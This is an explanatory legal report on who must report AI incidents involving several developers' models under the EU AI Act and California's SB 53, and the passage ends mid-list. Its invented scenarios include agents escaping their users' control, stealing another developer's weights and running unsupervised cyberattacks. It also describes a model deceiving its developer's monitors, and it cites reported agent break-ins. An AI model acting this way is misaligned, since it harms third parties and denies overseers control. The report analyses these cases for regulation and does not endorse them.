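# Who reports an AI incident when several developers' models were involved, under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

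## What is a multi-developer incident, and what do the two laws ask of each developer?

A multi-developer incident is a harmful event to which AI models from two or more developers contributed. A developer is any organisation that trains AI models. Two laws require the developers of the most capable models to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong: the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025. Under both laws, each company's duty concerns its own models. Legislators did not design either law around harm that arises between two companies' models, so it is not obvious whether both companies, one or neither must report it.

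### Models, AI systems, agents and deployers

An AI model is the product of training and consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its published answers to questions about the AI Act that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Chatbots are AI systems, as is hospital software that proposes drug doses. A system can contain several models, and the same model can be part of thousands of systems.

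The Act does not define an agent. The Commission's working description is something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for instance by calling another program, in ways that may change that environment. Such an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model (a model that can do a wide range of tasks) and will usually count as an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. For reporting, which companies are involved matters more than whether the product is called an agent. When an agent buys electricity, one company trained the model inside it, a second may have built the product around the model, and a third may be running it.

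The AI Act defines these roles, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, reproduces the definitions. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses a dosing tool is a deployer, the software company that sells the tool is the system's provider, and the company that trained the model inside it is the model's provider.

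California's terms differ, and "deploy" is easy to misread. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, which is nearly the opposite of what a European deployer does. Below, "deployer" has its European meaning.

### How several developers' models end up in one event

The loosest connection arises when two companies run agents built on different developers' models, and the agents meet in a market, an email thread or a shared piece of software. Each agent then responds to what the other does. Nobody designed this combination, and quite possibly nobody has a record of both agents' actions.

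A pipeline is a product that someone has designed so that one model's output becomes another model's input. For example, a company might use a cheap model to sort customers' letters and a stronger one, from a different developer, to answer them. If the cheap model misfiles a letter, the mistake carries over into the answer, and nothing in the stronger model's input marks it as a mistake. The company that built the pipeline can in principle look at every step, but each model's developer sees at most the requests that reached its own model.

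Merging combines different developers' models most closely. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), and a person can combine two such sets into a single new model. With agents and pipelines, each developer's model still runs separately, so an investigator can at least examine what it did. After a merge, there is only the new model to examine, and whether the original models played any part in its behavior is as much a legal question as a technical one.

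An incident is multi-developer when it involves models from more than one developer. A thousand agents run by a hundred companies involve only one developer if they are all built on the same developer's model.

The drafters partly anticipated this. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". Harm from such a combination falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it. Neither legislature specified who reports when the other system or software contains another developer's model.

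### The European duty

The AI Act's duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the Commission, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

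These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is, roughly, an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed kinds of harm, including a person's death. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025 for showing compliance, accept specific deadlines. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises these as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

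The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists incident reporting among the duties that began on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission had said that it would spend the first year mostly on technical exchanges with providers. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems but, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows, kept the August 2025 date for general-purpose models.

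One large exception is that providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this exception may also cover a version released now, because it treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training) as the same model, whatever its name. So an event in late 2026 could involve one developer whose duty has begun and another whose duty has not, even if both released their latest versions in the same week.

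### The Californian duty

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (SB 53's term for a general-purpose model) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. When a frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident that concerns "one or more of its frontier models", it must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Critical safety incidents fall into four narrow categories. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

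Under SB 53, all frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. A frontier developer is large if its revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53's text has no general starting date. *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, which the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote before Newsom signed the bill, gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the law, including incident reporting. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file incident reports confidentially.

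California's 15-day reporting deadline may get shorter. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by the governor recommended a 48-hour window and wider reporting of safety incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These are recommendations for future bills, so the 15-day deadline still applies.

### One developer, its own models

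SB 53 explicitly ties a developer to its own models with the words "its frontier models". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, and the Cal OES reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a model that nobody outside the company has used can still give rise to a report. The EU duty applies to models on the EU market, but the Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU.

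Under the EU AI Act, limiting the duty to a provider's own models is the author's inference. The Commission says providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, without specifying that the incidents must involve their own models. But it also says that once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, "its provider" takes on the extra obligations, and it describes a serious incident in this context as an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose AI model. The natural reading is that a provider answers for the models that brought it under the duty.

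On the rival reading, a provider would have to report relevant information about any serious incident it came across, whoever made the model. The Code of Practice gives this reading a little support because, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must monitor media reports and incident databases. But a company would need to monitor those anyway to learn what its own model had done, and it would be odd for the EU to make each provider report on its competitors without saying so.

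A developer does not have to report on another developer's behalf, and its own report does not fulfill the other's duty to report. SB 53 does not provide for a joint report or a lead reporter. The Legislature did consider letting one filing replace another. It allowed Cal OES to designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, so that a developer following the federal rule satisfies the Californian one, but it made no such arrangement between developers.

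The legal tests also apply to each developer separately. Suppose one developer trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another used 5 × 10^25. Both models are above the EU threshold, so the Act presumes that they carry systemic risk, but only the first is above California's. If both models contribute to the same disaster, SB 53 can require the first developer to report. SB 53 imposes no duty on the second unless a larger model makes it a frontier developer, and even then the law only encourages it to report on the smaller model. Two developers that both have to report in California can have different deadlines for the same event, because the 15 days run from discovery.

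### Three invented scenarios

The three scenarios here are invented. In all of them, P and Q are developers based in California that also offer their models in the EU. Each has revenue well above $500 million and trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. Each brought its model to the EU market after 2 August 2025 and had released nothing earlier from the same pre-training run. Who must report in these scenarios therefore never depends on company size or starting dates.

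In Scenario A, two energy-trading firms each let an agent buy and sell electricity without asking a person first. One firm's agent runs on P's model and the other's on Q's. The first agent cuts its offers, and the second takes this as a sign of falling prices and holds supply back. The first responds in turn, and within minutes the two have taken enough power out of the market to cause a blackout. A patient who depends on a breathing machine dies. Each agent did roughly what its firm had set it up to do.

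Scenario B is a pipeline. A software company sells hospitals a tool in which P's model summarises a patient's notes and Q's model proposes drug doses from the summary. One patient's summary omits their kidney failure, and Q's model proposes a dose that would have been safe if the patient's kidneys were healthy. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient dies.

In Scenario C, somebody downloads P's and Q's open weights, merges them and publishes the merged model. Somebody else runs it as an agent. Without meaningful human supervision, the agent carries out a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in property damage but hurts nobody.

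Under either law, each scenario has three possible outcomes. If both developers must report, the authority receives two accounts of one event, which may differ, from companies that may not know of each other's filing. If only one must report, the authority receives, for example, P's account but not Q's. If neither must report, the authority has no developer's report on file, even if the event was widely covered in the news.

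The two laws apply independently, so each scenario needs separate answers for Europe and California, which may differ. An answer of "none" refers only to developers. In California, a member of the public could still report any of the three events. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers and may review the others.

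## When must a provider report to the EU AI Office an incident that other developers' models helped to cause?

A provider probably has to report such an incident whenever it has good reason to suspect that its own model was one of the causes, however many other developers' models contributed. The AI Act does not state this explicitly. It is the author's interpretation of three passages that are hard to reconcile, and another interpretation would allow every provider involved not to report. The Code of Practice supports the broader duty and sets deadlines for it, but only for companies that signed the Code.

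### From the model to the harm

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to track and report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, quotes the provision as requiring them to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". The provision does not specify what part a provider's model must have played in the incident, so that has to be determined from elsewhere in the Act.

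The answer depends partly on how Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident. In the wording that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, it is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of the EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

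According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty or override an article.

Together, these passages describe two causal steps. The use of a model causes an incident in an AI system, and the incident leads to harm. The words "directly or indirectly" apply only to the second step. For the first, the recital uses only the verb "causes", and the articles contain no wording on it.

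This gap hardly matters for a simple chatbot built on one model, because whatever goes wrong usually comes from that model. When there are several contributors, the gap can determine who reports. In Scenario B, the hospital tool's error clearly led to the patient's death, but it is less clear which model caused the error. P's model left out the kidney failure, Q's model proposed the dose, and the software company connected the two without a check that would have caught the omission.

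On a wide reading of "causes", a model causes an incident if the incident would not have happened without it. Several things can pass this "but-for" test at once. On a narrow reading, the model has to be the main cause, or at least the part that failed. The narrow reading has decent textual support, since the legislators included "indirectly" in the definition but not in the recital. The but-for test also has no clear limit. If a trading agent in Scenario A relied on a weather forecast written by a third developer's model, that model might pass the test too, and the AI Office would learn little from a report about it.

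The author still prefers the wide reading. A recital cannot narrow Article 55(1)(c), which contains no causal test. It would also be strange to accept a remote connection between a system's failure and a death but require a close one between the model and that failure, when the report is meant to tell the AI Office about the model. Some limit on remoteness is still needed, but the Act does not supply one.

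A model's provider must report a serious incident in an AI system, even though that system may belong to another company. The Commission's published answers avoid this mismatch by treating the incident as the model's own, but the Act's definition still refers to "an AI system", in the singular. If two agents do harm only through their effect on each other, a provider could argue that neither system had an incident of its own.

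Whether that argument works depends on the meaning of "incident", which the Act does not define separately. DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticised the definition of "serious incident" because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The word "malfunctioning" in that definition already covers systems that fail. If "incident" is to add anything, it should cover harmful events in which a system worked as its owner intended, and each of the two agents then had an incident. This is this report's interpretation, and official guidance does not settle the question. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, concerns high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and does not address reports under Article 55.

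### How much suspicion is enough

Companies that signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have more guidance, because Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers incident reporting. According to act legal, the Commission and the AI Board consider the Code an adequate way of showing compliance. However, the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so Commitment 9 cannot change what counts as a serious incident.

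Measure 9.1 requires a signatory to look for incidents in outside sources, including social media posts and research papers. The signatory must also help others report incidents by telling users, downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on its model) and other outsiders about any direct reporting channels. These outsiders may contact either the signatory or the AI Office. In Scenario B, the software company could therefore write to P alone, and Measure 9.1 would not require P to tell Q.

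Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send an initial report if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the listed harms. It must also report if it establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" such a causal relationship between its model and the harm. Each signatory judges this for itself, although the measure is written in the plural.

This wording resolves much of the uncertainty in the Act, at least for signatories. "Directly or indirectly" covers every causal step from the model to the harm, so it no longer matters whether an AI system comes between them. Suspicion is enough to require a report, so a provider cannot wait for proof. Measure 9.3 also does not excuse a provider whose model contributed less than another developer's.

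The chapter's glossary does not define "reasonable likelihood", so it is unclear how strong a provider's suspicion must be. The term presumably means more than a bare possibility, because otherwise every provider would have to report every death near any product that used its model. It probably doesn't mean more likely than not, because a company that thinks its model probably caused a death does more than suspect it. Outsiders also cannot see where companies draw the line. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no information on any of them. That was before enforcement began, and the companies may since have written such frameworks.

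The words "their model" also support the reading that a provider reports only on its own models. The drafters used broader wording where they wanted signatories to consider other companies' models. For instance, a signatory may have to reassess its safety framework after serious incidents or near misses "involving their models or similar models", and a similar model can be a competitor's. Measure 9.3 does not mention similar models. P may therefore have to reassess its framework after an incident with Q's model, but it does not have to report the incident.

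### Two days or fifteen

The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of the obligations that protect fundamental rights.

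Signatories may miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

Cybersecurity breaches are not among the Act's four harms. Since the Act's definition prevails, a signatory could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to one of the four, such as serious harm to property. Another reading is that the drafters regarded a serious breach as a serious incident in itself, and that signatories accepted this when they signed. Events in 2026 have not settled the question. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI after thousands of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had used a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard. That harm does not obviously match any of the four. Yet according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*,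 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, named after the software repository RubyGems. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

The reporting period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". Involvement requires less than causation, and the difference could matter when several models were used. Suppose P learns on 3 March that one of the trading agents in Scenario A ran on its model. On 20 March, the grid operator publishes its finding that the agents' trades caused the blackout, which gives P its first reason to suspect that its model contributed. If knowing that the model was in use counts as awareness of its involvement, the 10-day deadline for reporting the patient's death passed on 13 March, a week before P had any reason to report.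 If "involvement" means involvement that led to the harm, P has until 30 March.

The later date makes more sense. Measure 9.3 begins with involvement that "led to" a harm, and "the involvement" at the end of the same sentence most naturally refers back to it. But a lawyer advising P would point out that the earlier reading is possible, and that reporting early has little downside because, according to the recitals to the chapter, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Q's reporting period runs separately. If Q does not learn until June that its model ran the other agent, its report on the same death can arrive three months after P's without being late.

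A provider that has not signed the Code must report "without undue delay" under the Act, but has no fixed deadline. It has not accepted the Code's "reasonable likelihood" threshold, so it and a signatory can apply different tests to the same death under the same article. The Code also leaves room to exempt small and medium-sized providers from some reporting commitments.

### What the two reports would contain

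Under Measure 9.2, providers report nine items, each "to the best of their knowledge". Items 1 to 7 belong in the initial report, and the root cause analysis and any related patterns can follow later. If a provider does not yet have some of the information, it must say so in the report. The table shows what P and Q might write about Scenario B.

| Item | P's report | Q's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Date of the summary; date of the death | Date of the proposed dose; date of the death |
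| 2. Harm and victim | Death of a patient | Death of a patient |
| 3. Chain of events | The summary omitted kidney failure, the tool proposed a dose and a nurse gave it | The summary did not mention kidney failure, the model proposed a normal dose and a nurse gave it |
| 4. Model involved | P's model | Q's model |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | The patient's notes and the summary | The summary and the proposed dose |
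| 6. Provider's response | Tests for missing diagnoses | A rule that the model must ask about kidney function |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities, if any | Possibly none | Possibly a warning to makers of similar tools |
| 8. Root cause | Why the model dropped a diagnosis | Why the model proposed a dose without kidney data |
| 9. Related patterns | Other summaries with missing diagnoses | Other doses based on incomplete summaries |

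Item 8 is where Q's report comes closest to mentioning P's model. The root cause analysis has to cover the factors behind the model's output, "including the inputs used", and Q's input was P's output. But Q only has to describe the text its model received. It does not have to find out who or what wrote that text, and may be unable to. In Scenario A the connection is weaker still, because each agent's input was a set of market prices and offers with no sign of the model behind them.

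Item 4 refers to "the model involved", in the singular. The nine items are a minimum, so P can also name Q's model if it knows about it, but P has no duty to ask.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says the Commission wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help companies keep to the Code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the form's fields as in line with the information that Commitment 9 requires. If so, the table's rows are also a fair guide to the form. No row concerns another provider's model or report, and neither Digital Policy Alert nor act legal mentions an extra field for these. That is good evidence, though not proof, that the form has no such field. Act legal also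 remarks that one would expect a field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the form lacks this too.

The draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (September 2025), is more elaborate, but it has no field for a second provider's model. It has fields for the type of report and for a reference number that the authority assigns, and a line for where the submitter or others have already reported the incident and under which law. That line is in a block about other reporting obligations, so it seems meant to collect reports under other laws, such as data protection law. A company could probably use it to mention another provider's filing, but only if it knew of one.

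After the initial report, a signatory has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once "the Signatory" has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so P and Q can close the same incident at different times. P might finish in a month by fixing its summaries, while Q is still working out whether its model should ever propose a dose from a summary alone.

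If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the Code allows a signatory to include them in its report on the first. The Code has no provision for several companies to report one incident together. Measure 9.4 requires each signatory to keep its records for at least five years, so an investigator who later suspects that two reports describe the same death should still be able to compare the underlying documents.

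### Scenario A: the trading agents

Assume that the blackout happened in the EU and that both P and Q signed the Code.

On the reading that requires both providers to report, each trading firm's agent is an AI system, and each had an incident even though it did roughly what its firm had set it up to do. The agents' offers led to the blackout, which led indirectly to the patient's death. P's model produced one agent's offers and Q's model produced the other's. If either model had been absent, the spiral would not have happened, so each was a cause. Each provider owes a report once it has reason to suspect this. A person died, so the 10-day deadline applies. The two-day deadline for infrastructure would also apply if the disruption was "irreversible", which is doubtful for a blackout unless the grid suffered lasting damage.

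The same facts can also be read to mean that neither provider has to report. Each agent made offers that would have been harmless in an ordinary market. No AI system malfunctioned, and the problem arose between two systems, while the definition covers an incident of "an AI system". P can argue that cutting an offer is a normal commercial act and that the blackout happened because the other side held supply back. Q can make the same argument in reverse. Both can add that the trading firms chose to let agents trade without human approval. If "causes" in Recital 115 means "is the main cause of", each provider can honestly conclude that its model did not cause the incident.

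This second reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's words, because "incident" would then add almost nothing to "malfunctioning", and each provider could use the other's contribution to discount its own. It conflicts even more clearly with the Code, whose drafters accepted indirect causes and reasonable suspicion. On the author's reading, then, both P and Q must report.

The AI Office could still receive no report, because the duty under the Code depends on what each provider knows or suspects. P's records may contain only a few routine offers to sell electricity. If neither company ever has reason to connect those offers with the blackout, neither breaks the rules by not reporting it. Whether a developer can find out that its model played a part is a separate, partly technical question.

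### Scenario B: the hospital tool

Scenario B avoids the problem of two systems, because the hospital tool is a single AI system containing both models. The tool gave a dangerous recommendation and a patient died, so an incident clearly occurred, assuming again that the hospital is in the EU.

The case for two reports is also stronger here. P's model made the original mistake, and Q's model did nothing wrong with the information it had, but the test does not depend on fault. The Code's list refers to the model's outputs that "(directly or indirectly) led to" the incident, and a nurse acted on the output of Q's model. The AI Office would probably want both reports, because it would learn from P's that a summary can omit a diagnosis and from Q's that a model will propose a dose without knowing how well the patient's kidneys work.

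Two arguments could lead to no report at all. The more obvious one is that the software company caused the incident, because it chose the two models, decided that the second would see only a summary, and sold the result to hospitals. On the narrow reading of "causes", P's summary was only an intermediate step, and Q's answer was right for the summary it received. Article 73 determines whether the software company has its own duty to report, but P and Q keep their duties under Article 55 either way.

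The other argument a provider could make is that Article 55(1)(c) covers only incidents in which a systemic risk has become real, and that an isolated death belongs under the ordinary rules for products. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and one wrong dose in one hospital does not fit that definition. Recital 115 introduces the reporting duty immediately after it mentions efforts to prevent the risks of models "that may present systemic risks". The Code also calls for signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

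This is the stronger of the two arguments, and it could matter far beyond this scenario, since most deaths that involve a chatbot or a medical tool are isolated. But the definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person", with no minimum scale, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting a death. Article 55(1)(c) uses the defined term without limiting it to systemic risks. A single death can also be the first sign of a fault in thousands of other products built on the same model, which is a reason to report it early. The author reads these provisions as requiring both to report here as well.

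In practice, one report seems more likely than two. Anyone comparing the notes with the summary can see that P's model made a mistake, but Q's staff could check their own records and find that their model gave a sensible answer to the question it received. If Q's staff treat "causal relationship" as a question of fault, Q will not file, and P's report need not mention Q.

### If a provider stays silent

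The AI Office could then ask Q directly. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over the documents and information needed to show compliance with Article 55. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after enforcement began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It has apparently made such requests after incidents too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the Office had questioned both companies about agents that hacked outside organisations, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to those incidents.

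But the Office has to know that Q's model was in the tool before it can question Q about Scenario B. P might name the software company in its report, and the software company could name Q. Q's employees could also tell the Office through its anonymous whistleblower channel.

Outsiders have fewer options. As Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains, the general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of model providers under Articles 53 to 55, so the patient's family could not use it to complain that Q had failed to report. A separate channel covers those obligations, but only downstream providers can use it, and only to complain about the provider of a model they built on. The software company in Scenario B built on both models, so it could complain about either provider. In Scenario A, a trading firm that built its own agent on P's model could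 complain about P but not about Q, even though the agent running on Q's model was also part of the spiral.

A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which gives a company unsure whether "causes" covers its model a reason to report. The AI Office discussed the Code's safety chapter with signatories in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, but by late October it appeared not to have published guidance on incidents with several contributors. In October, the legal scholar Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act had required a report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but might not require one for future incidents. Only one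 developer's agents took part in that break-in.

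## When must a frontier developer report such an incident to California?

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES if the event fits one of SB 53's four categories and concerns one of the developer's frontier models. If an event meets both conditions for two developers, each must report it. Most harm that several developers' models cause together will fit none of these narrow categories. On the author's reading, neither P nor Q has to report Scenario A or Scenario B.

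The California Legislature counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes real;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model that undermines its own developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

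Only the deception category can apply before anyone has come to harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, notes that lawmakers limited certain categories to events that actually result in harm, in response to opponents' concerns. So if someone intervenes just before agents from two developers together cause a disaster, neither developer normally has to report the near miss.

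### Whose incident is it?

A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its own frontier models. SB 53 does not define "pertaining to", which is looser than "causes" in the EU's recital. The categories for lost control and stolen weights refer to "a frontier model" without specifying whose. An event can therefore qualify as a critical safety incident because of one developer's model and also pertain to another developer's model.

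Suppose an agent running on Q's model gets out of its user's control, persuades a help-desk agent running on P's model to hand over a factory's access codes, and opens the wrong valve, badly burning a worker. Q must report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. P's model supplied the codes but stayed under control, so whether P must also report depends on the meaning of "pertaining to". P must report if the phrase means "connected with", but not if the incident pertains only to the model that got out of control.

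The author prefers the wider reading. Lawmakers could have written "caused by" but did not, and the Act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. One of those purposes, according to its findings, is to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But "pertaining to" still has limits. If P's model had only translated the factory's safety manual a year earlier, nobody would sensibly call the burn an incident pertaining to P's model.

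### One total, two reports

The catastrophe category depends on a long definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will materially contribute to great harm. Great harm means either that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or that property losses and damage exceed $1 billion. It has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

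- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Each developer's contribution is assessed separately, but the $1 billion threshold applies to the total damage from the incident. Suppose criminals use unsupervised agents built on P's and Q's models to attack a payments company. P's agents break in and Q's agents destroy the records, causing $1.2 billion in damage. Even if an accountant could attribute $700 million of that to P's agents and $500 million to Q's, both developers must report the full $1.2 billion, because each one's deployment of its model contributed to a loss of more than $1 billion.

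A developer's own share of the loss probably does not have to exceed $1 billion, because contributing to a loss means causing part of it.

The words "single incident" give the developers a better argument. If P's agents had attacked one company and Q's agents another on the same night, there might be one incident with $1.2 billion in damage or two that both fall short of the threshold. SB 53 does not say how to count them. The most sensible test seems to be whether the attacks were part of a common plan. Under that test, one group that attacks two companies causes one incident, and two groups that happen to exploit the same flaw cause two. Injuries and property damage are not added together, so an event that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

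SB 53 does not define "materially" either. It would be hard to call Q's contribution material if its agents had only translated the ransom note, and hard to deny that it was material if they had written half of the attack code. Between those two cases, each developer has to judge for itself whether its model's contribution was material, and P cannot justify not reporting by showing that Q's model contributed more.

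The risk must also have been foreseeable. P could argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent would respond to Q's. That argument has some force when two agents interact by chance, but much less in a pipeline, where somebody deliberately connected the models. It also weakens with every publicised incident of the same kind.

### Which model did it?

The phrase "a frontier model doing" requires identifying a model and what it did, which can be difficult when only the combined output of several models is harmful. Suppose a person asks P's model for some of the steps in making a nerve agent and Q's model for the rest. Each answer on its own would be of little use, but together they amount to expert-level help. On a strict reading, neither model provided such help, so no catastrophic risk became real, regardless of how many people died.

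A court could avoid that result by reading the singular to include the plural, so that two frontier models can count as jointly providing expert-level help. The rule of liberal construction would support this reading, and the author thinks it is right here because each model provided part of the help. The same reasoning is harder to extend to Scenario A, where the two agents' reactions to each other caused the shortage and neither agent did anything resembling an item on the list.

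The definition mentions "a frontier model" twice, once for the model whose deployment contributes to the harm and once for the model that does one of the listed things, and it does not require them to be the same model. Suppose P's model planned the attack on the payments company for a person who checked every step, and Q's agents then carried it out unsupervised. Only Q's model did one of the listed things, but P's deployment of its model contributed materially to the loss. Read literally, the definition covers both developers. If both mentions refer to the same model, only Q must report.

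The literal reading is slightly better, because lawmakers wrote "the frontier model" when they wanted to refer back to a particular model, in an exclusion discussed below. But a drafter who had a single model in mind throughout would probably have chosen the same words, as a lawyer for P would argue.

On either reading, neither developer would owe a report under this category if the agents that carried out the attack had run on a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. P's frontier model would still have planned the entire attack, but no frontier model would have carried it out.

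### Is another developer's model "other software"?

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. "Other software" can be read to include other AI models. An AI model is software in ordinary English, and the word "other" implies that the drafters thought so too. SB 53 also uses the phrase to define deployment, where it has to cover other models because companies routinely buy access to a model to combine it with others. The phrase can also be read to mean only conventional programs, such as browsers and databases, on the grounds that lawmakers would have written "other models" if they had meant them.

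The author thinks that another developer's model is "other software", but this makes little difference because the main definition already requires a model to contribute materially to the harm. The exclusion cannot help a developer whose model did so, even if another developer's model contributed more. It needs to be applied to each model separately. Otherwise, a trivial contribution from P's model could take the whole event outside the definition and excuse Q.

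Another exclusion covers information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". When P's model explains how to make a weapon, P can use this exclusion if a public textbook contains the same explanation, but not merely because Q's chatbot would have given the same answer.

### Control, weights and deception

The other three categories have no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A loss of control qualifies if it injures even one person, but SB 53 does not define the term. "Loss of control" presumably means something other than evasion, and probably something wider, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses different words for evasion, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A narrow reading would cover only evasion, as when a model gets round the people in charge of it or ignores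 an order to stop.

The Assembly committee's analysis offers some support for a much wider meaning. It describes loss of control as cases in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". One of its examples is a program learning a boat-racing game, which had not escaped from anyone but found that it could score more by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by finishing the race. But the passage surveys AI risks in general and does not explain the bill's wording. If the absence of direct human control were enough, developers would have to report every case in which an unattended agent hurt somebody. That is hard to reconcile with lawmakers having just narrowed the categories.

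The author's reading, which lies between the two, is that people lose control of a model when it acts outside the limits they set, or when they try to steer or stop it and cannot. People who choose to let a model act alone have not lost control of it until one of those things happens.

If an agent running on Q's model breaks into P's servers and copies P's weights, and somebody later uses the copy to injure a person, P must report. On the wider reading of "pertaining to", Q must too, because the agent that stole the weights ran on its model.

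Deception is the category that fits multi-developer events worst. It applies only when a model deceives "the frontier developer" in order to get round the safeguards of "its frontier developer". Three variations show where the line falls:

- P's model hides what it is doing from P's own monitoring. The category can apply, and P reports.
- P uses Q's model to monitor P's model, and P's model fools it. The category can still apply, because the monitoring belongs to P even though Q trained the monitor.
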